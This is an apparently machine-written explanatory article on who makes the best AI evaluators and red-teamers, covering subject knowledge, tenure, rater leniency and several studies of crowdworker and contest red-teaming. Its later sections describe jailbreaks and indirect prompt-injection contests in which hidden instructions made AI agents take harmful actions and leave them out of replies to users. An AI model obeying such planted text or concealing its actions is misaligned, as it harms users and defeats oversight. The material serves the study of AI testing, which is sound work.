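# Long-Serving Specialists and Rotating Generalists in AI Evaluation and Red Teaming

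## What evaluators do, and three differences between them

Evaluators test AI systems to find out what the systems can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they could cause. Much of this work resembles an exam, where a tester gives a model a fixed list of questions and scores the answers. Red teaming is the adversarial part of the work, in which the tester looks for weaknesses by trying to make the system fail or cause harm. The companies that build AI models do both kinds of testing, and so do contractors, university researchers, volunteers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

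The term "red team" comes from military war games, where it meant the team that played the enemy. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) recounts how computer security adopted the term for simulated break-ins. AI developers then borrowed it from computer security, and its meaning has narrowed with chatbots. After DEF CON 2024, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that most people there used "AI red-teaming" to mean typing prompts into a language model until it produced something bad. A prompt that gets a model past its own rules is called a jailbreak. Jailbreaking a chatbot can take nothing more than ordinary language, which helps explain why the hobby spread so fast after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws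 on interviews that winter with 28 early practitioners, including professors, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), an artist and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

Very different people do this work, and whoever staffs it has to choose among them. The work has several parts, which call for different abilities. People usually describe the choice as "specialist versus generalist", but that phrase covers several differences between people. They often assume that a long-serving specialist will catch failures that a generalist passing through would miss, which may be right.

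### Choosing, provoking, recognising

A parent asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller to give a small child. The chatbot's reply is friendly and neatly calculates a dose from the child's weight, but the dose is several times too high. Nothing in the tone reveals the mistake. What does it take for a tester to catch it before the parent does?

Somebody first has to choose to test children's doses at all. A general chatbot can fail in endless ways, and any test covers only a small part of them. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. One of them oversaw a tool that writes comments under social media posts. That person's team of four received a ready-made list of keywords, divided it up and discussed only those keywords. Even a skilled team is unlikely to look for failures outside such a list. Testing frameworks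 can take over the tedious work of running a prompt many times, but as CSET noted, they cannot decide which failures to look for.

Next the tester has to provoke the failure. If the tester asks plainly, the chatbot may well give the right dose. It might give the wrong one only when the parent states the weight in pounds, mentions a second medicine, or has been chatting for forty messages. If the chatbot refuses to discuss doses, the tester has to persuade it to. This takes attack skill, which is skill at handling models rather than knowledge of medicines. Chance also matters, since the same prompt can produce a safe answer nine times and a dangerous one the tenth. At DEF CON's 2024 red-teaming event, participants therefore had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

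Someone also has to recognise the failure. Most adults can tell that a bigoted rant is a bad output, but only someone who knows the right dose of a drug, or thinks to look it up, will notice a wrong one. The DEF CON judges worked the whole weekend to check every submitted report by hand.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers that includes an experiment, shows how much depends on this step. The experiment applied eight ways of judging harmfulness to the same model outputs. The share of attacks counted as successful changed with the judge and cutoff, and in one comparison so did which model was rated more robust. The test was small, with English prompts from a single dataset, two models and two attacks. But because the outputs were the same each time, the differences can only have come from the judging.

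Some errors are also much easier to recognise than others. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports how well AI judges distinguished sound cases from those with eight types of planted clinical error. The judges scored between 0.83 and 0.93 on wrong doses, units, codes and patient identifiers, but between 0.45 and 0.74 on missing steps and misused clinical evidence. A dose several times too high is therefore comparatively easy to catch, at least for an AI judge, while a chatbot's failure to ask whether the child has already had some of the medicine today would probably be harder. The results also suggest that some judges noticed an error but did not flag it.

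Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners and divided the work into three similar stages: framing the task, building a set of adversarial prompts, and evaluating models against it. Their stages describe how a dataset is made, whereas choosing, provoking and recognising describe the work on a single failure from start to finish. They also found that practitioners' disciplines influenced whether they framed the task as open exploration or as classification.

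The three steps multiply. Write the chance that an evaluator finds a given failure in one pass (the detection probability) as

P(find) = P(choose) × P(provoke) × P(recognise),

where each chance assumes that the step before it succeeded. Say a physician has an 80% chance of thinking to test children's doses, a 10% chance of drawing out the bad answer and a 95% chance of spotting it. The product is just under 8%. Perfect medical judgement at both ends would raise it only to 10%, while raising the chance of provoking the failure to 50% would take it to 38%. These figures are made up, and a real evaluator's weak step may lie elsewhere, but they show why "who is the better evaluator?" has no answer until one knows which step is failing.

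### Knowledge, tenure and rotation

Now for the people. Three differences hide inside "specialist versus generalist".

- **Subject knowledge** is professional knowledge of the subject under test. A domain specialist has it. A generalist lacks it, but may be a very skilled tester.
- **Tenure** is how long a person has done the same evaluation work, on the same kind of system or in the same organisation. Twenty years on a hospital ward add nothing to it.
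- **Rotation** is the movement of evaluators between systems, subjects or employers, whether a rule requires it or people simply leave.

An evaluator can rotate between systems and still have a long tenure. Two of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed worked for outsourcing firms and tested whatever the current client or project required, while others stayed with one field, such as e-commerce or psychological therapy. A contractor like the first two could work in red teaming for ten years without spending more than a few weeks on any one system.

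Four invented evaluators, each with a rough counterpart in real life, show how the differences come apart.

A physician might come in for one day to read a chatbot's medical answers. *ClinicalBench* (2026) gives an idea of what such a person can add. A single emergency physician scored a model's answers to 120 questions under two conditions, without knowing which was which, and also checked the reference answers used for automatic scoring. The physician rated 44% of the reference answers fully correct and 29.5% wrong. No second physician checked these ratings, but making them took medical knowledge. A visiting physician would probably spot a bad painkiller dose at once, but only if the chatbot produced it that day.

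A full-time jailbreaker with no science degree, who has spent years working on whichever model is newest, could probably get a chatbot that usually refuses such requests to name a dose, but might not know that the dose was dangerous. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on one public jailbreaking platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

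A biologist in a third year of testing at a government institute is the only one of the four with both subject knowledge and long service as an evaluator in a scientific field. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* advert asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience. The job includes deciding what to test and how to test it, and telling scientifically meaningful outputs from "merely plausible-sounding" ones. The biologist keeps the same subject and employer, but the systems change as new models arrive. Outside that subject, for example on questions about children's painkillers, a virologist may be little better than a careful layperson.

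Companies also recruit crowdworkers online to rate answers for small sums. Many do only a few tasks and leave, but some stay much longer. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, a study of image labelling on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) estimated that the busiest 1% of workers on the study's largest task put in about 45 eight-hour days each. Such a worker has no subject qualification, considerable tenure and, for those weeks, perhaps little rotation.

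| Evaluator | Knows the subject? | Time in the work | Moves around? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Yes | One day | No time to |
| Full-time jailbreaker | No | Years | Constantly, between models |
| Institute biologist | Yes, within biology | Third year | New models, same subject and employer |
| Crowdworker | No | Minutes to months | Usually, though some stay on one task |

### Why comparing doctors with laypeople does not test tenure

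Suppose a researcher gives twenty doctors and twenty laypeople an hour each with the chatbot, and the doctors report three times as many dangerous doses. That would be good evidence that medical knowledge helps, but it wouldn't show how tenure affects performance, because all forty people are on their first day as evaluators. The doctors' years of experience are in treating patients. After a year of testing chatbots, they might find more dangerous doses because they had learned where the models tend to make mistakes, or fewer because they had begun to skim.

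Comparing veteran evaluators with new ones would be better, but people who are bad at a job, or bored by it, tend to leave. Hata and colleagues saw something similar when they randomly assigned crowdworkers different standards for acceptable work. Weaker workers often dropped out when the standard was high, and workers did not adjust the quality of their work to suit the standard. A group of veterans can therefore look better than a group of novices even if nobody has learned anything.

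In a proper test, a researcher would randomly assign doctors with similar training either to test chatbots for a year or to start fresh at the end of that year. All the doctors would then test the same unfamiliar chatbot, with the same known set of dangerous doses to find, and the researcher would record which ones each doctor found. To test rotation as well, the researcher would split the year-long group, keeping half on one chatbot and moving the other half between several.

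### No direct test of tenure

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, or a simpler version of it. Searches of computer-science preprints up to December 2026 turned up no study that assigned AI evaluators to long or short tenure and counted the failures they found. The searches did not cover medical journals, so such a study may exist there.

This is probably partly because the field is young. More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had under a year of red-teaming experience, and the longest-serving had four years. Some organisations do record experience. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a defence against jailbreaks, and its application form asked whether they were new to jailbreaking, part-time hobbyists or full-time "bug-bounty hunters", who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Most had tried jailbreaking before. The paper's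 appendix reports the distribution of answers but does not compare the groups' results. Even that comparison would be a weak test of the effect of experience, because applicants rated themselves and experience was not randomly assigned.

The limited evidence on whether long experience helps is mixed. Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 people in which those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. But a quick learner could gain that knowledge in a month, so it is a poor measure of experience. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the red-teaming company Gray Swan, told Kahn that an undergraduate could become fairly competent "without years and years of experience". His company depends on a supply of newcomers, so he has an interest in saying this, and becoming competent is easier than finding what others miss.

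The closest thing to a test comes from data labelling, where people sort or describe texts and images so that AI models can learn from them. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people mark attempts at manipulation in written dialogues. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the other fifteen were adolescents, parents and teachers. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 more over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch. The experts named 2.28 possible consequences per dialogue the first time and 3.27 the second, while the non-experts' figure barely changed (2.45 to 2.51). Agreement among the experts also rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while agreement among the non-experts stayed flat.

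This result suggests that practice helps people more when they already know the subject. If that holds for AI evaluation, a year of testing would help the physician more than the crowdworker. But the evidence is weak. The dialogues had no answer key, so a longer list of consequences is not necessarily a better one, as the researchers acknowledge. Everybody had already seen the 30 dialogues once, so some of the gain may come from a second reading. Two weeks is also very short compared with a career in evaluation.

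Accuracy changes less over longer periods on easier work. Hata and colleagues followed crowdworkers for three to nine months. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy in describing images went from 97.9% when they started to 96.6% at the end. In writing questions and answers about images it went from 88.4% to 87.5%, and in checking other people's answers from 88.1% to 89.0%. The workers got faster without getting noticeably better or worse. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a smaller example of the same speedup.

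*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports that the median time three people took to label the mood of a tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. They also more often gave the same label several times in a row, which could be a sign of habit, though speed had no clear link with quality.

Hata and colleagues could even predict a worker's accuracy in the last tenth of their tasks from the first five, with an average error of 3.4%. But describing a photograph takes no knowledge that most adults lack, and nobody is trying to hide what it shows, so the result may not apply to spotting dangerous doses. If it did, picking the right person on the first day would matter more than keeping them for a year.

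## Judging outputs: when subject knowledge reveals an error

The parent asking about painkillers can see that the chatbot's reply answers the question, is polite and easy to follow, and multiplies weight by dose correctly. In ordinary life these are fair signs of quality, because people who write clearly about medicine usually know something about it. They are much weaker signs with a language model, which writes just as smoothly when the content is wrong. The reply's only error is the number of milligrams per kilogram, which the parent can't judge.

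Experts notice errors when they read AI answers in their own fields. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports what scholars found wrong with AI answers to questions about research. Five of them worried that plausible but incorrect statements would mislead non-experts. In one case, a model asked to compare older and newer studies missed the main advance in method and offered generic contrasts that wouldn't look out of place to an outsider.

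Omissions are even harder for an outsider to notice, because a plan that leaves out a necessary urine culture looks sensible to a reader who doesn't know the test belongs there. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, along with altered versions of the same cases. Following the worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. Across the systems, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed.

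### Sensitivity and leniency

A rater may approve a bad answer because they saw nothing wrong with it or because they had a doubt and let it go. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to measure them separately. Sensitivity is how well a rater tells good answers from bad ones, and leniency is how readily the rater approves an answer when in doubt. Both are calculated from the number of bad answers the rater flags (hits) and the number of good answers the rater flags by mistake (false alarms).

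Suppose three people each read 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones in random order.

| Rater | Wrong answers flagged (hits) | Right answers flagged (false alarms) | Sensitivity (d′) | Leniency (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ben | 60 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 40 | 22 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns use the formulas of signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Then

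d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A d′ of 0 means the rater flags good and bad answers at the same rate. A positive c means the rater is lenient, and a negative c means the rater is strict.

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and each judges 150 of the 200 answers correctly. But Ana lets 10 wrong answers through, while Ben lets through 40. Counting only the errors each person caught would make Ana look more expert than Ben, when she is just more suspicious. Cleo is as lenient as Ben but worse at telling right from wrong. An instruction to flag anything doubtful could quickly get Ben to judge answers as Ana does. The same instruction would lead Cleo to flag more good and bad answers alike, because she lacks a way to tell them apart.

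Experts don't have perfect sensitivity either, and they don't always act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. Given one planted error and one correct output, the experts agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That corresponds to a d′ of roughly 1, which is between Cleo's and Ben's. The experts rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, even where they seemed to have recognised a problem.

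### Laypeople and physicians on medical answers

Lay readers of medical advice resemble Cleo but are far more lenient. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a website where registered doctors reply. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Four physicians graded the AI answers, 56% as accurate and 44% as inaccurate. In one experiment, 96 online participants each read ten answers without knowing who or what had written them, drawn from a pool of 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate AI answers and 30 doctors' answers.

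The participants called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, and 87% of the inaccurate ones. If "not valid" counts as a flag, they had a hit rate of 13% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.5 and a leniency of about 1.4. Both figures are rough because they pool 96 people with different habits. A warning to be careful that made these readers as strict as Ben, without adding to their knowledge, would probably have given them the same results as Cleo, who caught 40% of the inaccurate answers and rejected 22% of the accurate ones.

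Participants also judged the doctors' replies valid less often than the inaccurate AI answers, accepting only 81% of the doctors' replies. The AI answers' fluency may explain this. On a five-point scale, participants rated their understanding of the accurate AI answers at 4.58, the inaccurate ones at 4.48 and the doctors' at 3.97. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained, in medical shorthand, that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 replied in one fluent sentence that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed".

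Three things weaken the result. GPT-3 is now a very old model. The participants were imagining themselves as patients and may have cared less than real patients would. Answers that most of the physicians graded "maybe" also counted as inaccurate, so a layperson who approved an "inaccurate" answer was not always making a serious mistake.

The physicians seem to have graded AI answers more strictly when they knew the source. Three of the four graders also rated the doctors' replies, knowing which replies came from doctors and which from AI, and they marked the AI answers significantly lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same material without knowing the source and showed no significant difference. The two groups were different people, so the label may not explain the whole gap. But a label can make physicians stricter without adding to their medical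 knowledge, and the grades from those who knew the source helped decide which answers counted as inaccurate.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected three newer models' answers to 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask medical questions. Five licensed physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written which. The physicians scored medical quality, while the laypeople scored how trustworthy an answer seemed, how easy it was to understand, and whether it gave clear steps to take (actionability).

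| Average rating (1–5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
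| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The physicians rated ChatGPT-5 well ahead on accuracy and completeness, though the researchers had capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness score. Laypeople trusted the models almost equally, with only 0.15 of a point between first and last. Their ratings for ease of understanding ran in the opposite direction to the physicians' ratings, and they found the answers from the model that physicians rated least accurate the easiest to read.

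The paper describes the lay ratings as showing "little separation" between models, which is true of trust but not of actionability. Laypeople's actionability ratings spanned 0.71 of a point, more than the physicians' accuracy ratings (0.54), and put the models in the same order as the physicians did. Anyone can see whether an answer tells them what to do. The physicians saw almost no difference in logical consistency. All three models made sense, but they differed in whether the medicine was right and complete, which laypeople are least able to judge.

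Afolabi and colleagues also checked whether lay ratings rose and fell with physicians' ratings across answers. A correlation of 1 means the ratings moved together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated. Lay trust had a correlation with physician-rated accuracy of 0.03 for ChatGPT-5, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. Its correlation with physician-rated logical consistency was 0.50 for ChatGPT-5, 0.11 for Claude and 0.45 for Gemini, so trust followed logical consistency much more closely than accuracy only for ChatGPT-5. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate (−0.37).

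None of these correlations is strong evidence on its own, because each is based on only 30 answers. The researchers calculated 45 such correlations and found eight statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance alone. The raters were ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, and five physicians, mostly at resident level. The physicians' averaged scores were only moderately reliable, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which implies about 0.16 for a single physician. The laypeople's averaged scores reached 0.50. With scores this noisy, the two groups' ratings could hardly correlate above 0.5 even if their opinions were identical. The Gemini correlation is therefore about as high as it could be, but the other two are still low.

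The study gives some evidence that a layperson's trust is a poor guide to medical accuracy, but it doesn't show how many errors laypeople would miss if their job were to find them. The researchers didn't ask the laypeople whether the answers were accurate, and the answers contained few blatant errors, since physicians flagged invented facts in under 1% of their ratings.

### Crowds that agree with each other

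Machine translation researchers ran into a similar problem earlier. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a study in which Freitag and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to mark errors in machine translations and compared the results with crowdworkers' scores. The two groups' ratings produced substantially different rankings of the translation systems. Either the translators' professional knowledge of the languages or their method, marking errors instead of giving scores, could have changed the rankings.

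Narayanan's own analysis uses a public dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries, which 16 AI systems had produced from 100 news articles. Both groups scored coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance under the same instructions. The experts' average scores barely correlated with the crowdworkers', with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07.

One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were responding to something in common rather than clicking at random. Their scores varied with the article but, unlike the experts' scores, contained no detectable information about which system had written the summary. The crowd ratings were therefore no use for choosing the best system, and the usual check, whether raters agree with each other, would not have revealed the problem. *LLM Judges Can Encode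 More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), which appears to use the same ratings, adds that the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score changed with the criterion.

Lack of subject knowledge is unlikely to explain the split, because checking a summary against a news article requires patience but not a degree. The two groups also followed different procedures. The experts rated everything twice, and the second time they could see one another's first scores. This raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The crowdworkers rated once, alone, and reached 0.49, which was higher than the experts' first-round agreement. Narayanan leaves the cause of the split open and doesn't claim that the experts were right.

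Crowds have done better on simple language tasks, where Snow and colleagues found in 2008 that the pooled labels of several crowdworkers could match those of experts. Pooling corrects mistakes that differ from person to person, but it makes the result less accurate when most people make the same mistake. If five people each label an item correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if each of the five has only a 13% chance of objecting to a bad answer, like the lay readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues, the majority will object less than 2% of the time.

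### Where experts disagree

All of these comparisons treat experts as the standard. Evidence from political science gives some reason to doubt how much specialists add. This evidence is indirect, because the raters were labelling texts such as speeches and newspaper paragraphs rather than looking for failures in AI outputs.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 published studies. One task was to decide whether a condition attached to a World Bank loan concerned fiscal policy. They labelled 100 texts from each study themselves, following written rules and without discussing hard cases. In the three studies where they could compare their labels with those of the original coders, they disagreed with the coders no more than with one another.

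They then recruited five specialists with doctorates, two for one study and three for another. For each study, the specialists labelled ten texts on which AI models mostly agreed and ten on which the models were most divided. Crowdworkers labelled the same texts. The table gives the share of identical labels. Two people choosing labels by coin toss would agree half the time.

| Pair of raters | Easy texts | Hard texts |
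|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two of the researchers | 93% | 60% |
| A specialist and a researcher | 90% | 56% |
| A specialist and a crowdworker | 68% | 66% |
| Two crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |

On the easy texts, the researchers did about as well as the specialists. On the hard texts, even the specialists performed close to chance, so specialist knowledge wasn't enough to judge them reliably. There were only 20 hard texts, so the smaller differences in the hard-text column probably mean little.

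This is weaker evidence for generalists than it seems, because the three researchers were Harvard doctoral students trained in political science. The study therefore compares deep knowledge of a topic with good knowledge of the field around it. The crowdworkers come closest to outsiders, and they agreed with the specialists only 68% of the time on the easy texts. Since those texts had fairly clear answers, most of the disagreement is probably error, though some of it may be due to inattention rather than ignorance.

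Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote the rules for one task, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three rose from 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance. Some of what looks like expert judgement can therefore go into a written guide. But the 24 linguistics students in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) still did not reach high agreement after written guidelines and a semester of practice. Their task was to classify how TED speakers express feelings and judgements. The study used one experienced linguist as its standard, so it can't show whether a second linguist would have agreed with the first.

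Medical specialists agreed much more when they rated specific actions rather than whole answers. For the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, they rated single actions, such as starting a named antibiotic at a stated dose, on a scale tied to World Health Organization definitions of harm. On actions that were appropriate or inappropriate, their scores fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. The physicians in the study by Afolabi and colleagues rated whole answers for qualities like completeness and agreed only moderately. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, and the 95.5% seems to leave out actions in the uncertain middle.

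How closely experts agree can depend on which quality they are rating, even within a single task. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how far AI replies to people seeking emotional support soothed, reframed or endorsed. Their agreement was 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsing. Because the sample was 60 replies, agreement on endorsing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

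For more subjective work, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored AI-generated business proposals. Three were researchers in language technology and six worked in the IT industry. They tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores, reasoning that a judgement is hard to copy if it rests on things outside the proposal. The model matched the experts' exact scores about a third of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4% of the time on innovativeness and 6% on whether anybody needed the product.

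Each expert had explained in a questionnaire how they assigned scores, but giving the model these criteria made it worse at imitating seven of the nine. Perhaps the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so they may have described a tidier process than the one they used. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though every change was by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, and the percentages could come from as few as eight.

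This is indirect evidence about disagreement, because one small model's failure to copy an expert may be due to the model and doesn't measure how far two experts differ. Lin and colleagues argue that experts can apply different but reasonable standards, so innovativeness may have no single correct score. That seems right for business proposals, but it wouldn't justify two physicians disagreeing about a child's dose.

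Experts can also differ without contradicting each other. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that experts who appraised the same cancer research papers generally named different but complementary limitations. A statistic based on identical answers would show poor agreement here, but a second expert with a different list is useful to someone looking for weaknesses.

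### Which judgements need a specialist

Subject knowledge matters most when the evidence of an error lies outside the text. A rater without it can still check a summary against its article, or see whether medical advice is clear or contradicts itself. For such work, care and a good procedure probably matter more than a degree. Wrong doses and omissions are harder to catch without subject knowledge, because the reply contains nothing to check them against.

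Subject knowledge can also reveal an error only when the question has an answer that the knowledge can establish. Physicians can establish the safe dose of a common painkiller for a child of a given weight, so a physician's objection to the chatbot's figure is more than an opinion. Medical training gives no special authority on whether the reply was warm enough. Physicians may well disagree about that, and a parent's view is at least as relevant.

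When the correct answer is settled, a specialist may be able to write down what a layperson needs to check it. A layperson with a table of safe doses could catch most wrong doses of the drugs in it, much as clearer rules helped the political science coders. Someone with medical knowledge still has to write the table, and answer keys can contain errors. The table also covers only the errors its writer thought of. A layperson using it would pass a reply that gave the right dose for a child but didn't include a question about whether the child had already taken some that morning.

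## Provoking failures: attack skill and subject knowledge

A table of safe doses helps testers catch a chatbot's error only if the chatbot gives a wrong dose during testing. Provoking that error is a separate task from spotting it, and testers can do it in two ways. They can push the chatbot to do something its developer trained it to refuse, which takes attack skill, or they can ask what a nurse or a parent would ask and check whether the answer is wrong. The second method doesn't require getting past a refusal, so knowing what nurses ask may matter more than attack skill.

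Most large exercises have concentrated on either attack skill or subject knowledge, and the two approaches have attracted different people. The evidence on which people provoke which failures comes entirely from tests of AI systems, while much of the evidence on tenure comes from other fields.

### Crowdworkers and 39,000 attacks

In 2022, the AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its language models (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Each worker held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. After every message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so each message had two chances to draw a harmful reply. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The workers made 38,961 attacks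 and reported success in about 35% of them.

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. They averaged around 620 attacks each, and the other workers averaged fewer than 30.

Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective each worker was per attack, using an AI model that scored how harmful the assistant's replies were. This measure is useful because it separates ability from volume, and some workers drew out clearly more harmful replies than others. But the difference is little evidence that long experience helps. In 2022 few people outside AI companies had a chatbot like this to practise on, so hardly any of the 324 workers can have been veterans. The better ones probably had more natural aptitude, took more care, chose more promising topics or learned during the project.

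The pay also affected what the workers did. Most came from Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so those who worked faster earned more per hour. Some wrote one template with a couple of blanks and filled it in repeatedly, which could add dozens of attacks to the total without revealing anything new. Another 17 workers came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour, so they had less reason to hurry.

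When reviewers labelled a sample of the attacks by topic, the most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating. Attacks in the last category succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Another 916 attacks tried to extract personal information, and the assistant seems to have made up at least some of the addresses it gave.

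Ganguli and colleagues saw no attack that asked for a malicious program, even though the models' training data included computer code. They suggest that more domain specialists might have tried one. In their own informal tests, they also found a type of successful attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks. This is only a hint that people who know a model well find things a large crowd doesn't, because the researchers differed from the crowdworkers in many other ways, including their technical knowledge and their reasons for doing the work.

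Ganguli and colleagues contrast their crowdworkers with the domain specialists who red-teamed the image generator DALL·E 2. The specialists reported some of the same harms, as well as copyright and trademark problems, which the crowdworkers' attacks didn't cover. But an image generator can copy a logo in ways a text model can't, so the difference may be due to the product rather than the testers.

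Some crowdworkers asked for things like bomb-building instructions, and the researchers didn't know whether these workers knew enough chemistry to tell working instructions from nonsense. Even on ordinary topics, people disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. When three reviewers and the original attacker rated the same conversations, their agreement was only 0.32, where 0 is chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure. A ranking of the best attackers would therefore depend a good deal on who did the scoring, much as *What Counts as Attack Success?* found for rankings of models.

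### Contests with prizes

More recent contests give testers a narrower task. The red-teaming company Gray Swan ran a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Contestants attacked AI agents, which are models that read emails, edit code or operate web pages on a user's behalf, by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave it out of its reply to the user.

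The organisers wrote the 41 scenarios and specified each harmful action, and automated judges decided whether an attack had worked. Contestants therefore had little need to choose what to test or to recognise failures, so the results measure almost only their ability to provoke them.

The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). Every model failed some of the time. The 50 most active contestants, about a ninth of the total, accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes.

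The attacks that worked most widely came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in at least three different scenarios.

| Attack family | Scenarios in which it worked | Models on which it worked | Successful attacks | People who contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Second | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Third | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
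| Fourth | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Fifth | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Each of the first four families came from a different person, partly because the researchers grouped attacks by similarity of wording. Someone who reuses their own good attack with a few words changed will create a family alone, and two people who have the same idea but phrase it differently may end up in separate families. Even so, one contestant's text worked in about half of the scenarios, which persistence alone seems unlikely to explain. The contestant may have had years of practice or one very good idea.

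In a larger Gray Swan contest in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The paper calls the contestants "expert red-teamers", although the contest was public. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and got each model to produce every type of forbidden behaviour.

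In a third contest, the share of players who succeeded fell sharply as the tasks got harder. The security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran the ten-day event in September 2025. It had 11 challenges, and in most of them players had to get an AI system to reveal protected information. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of active players solved the introductory challenge and about 34% solved the last one.

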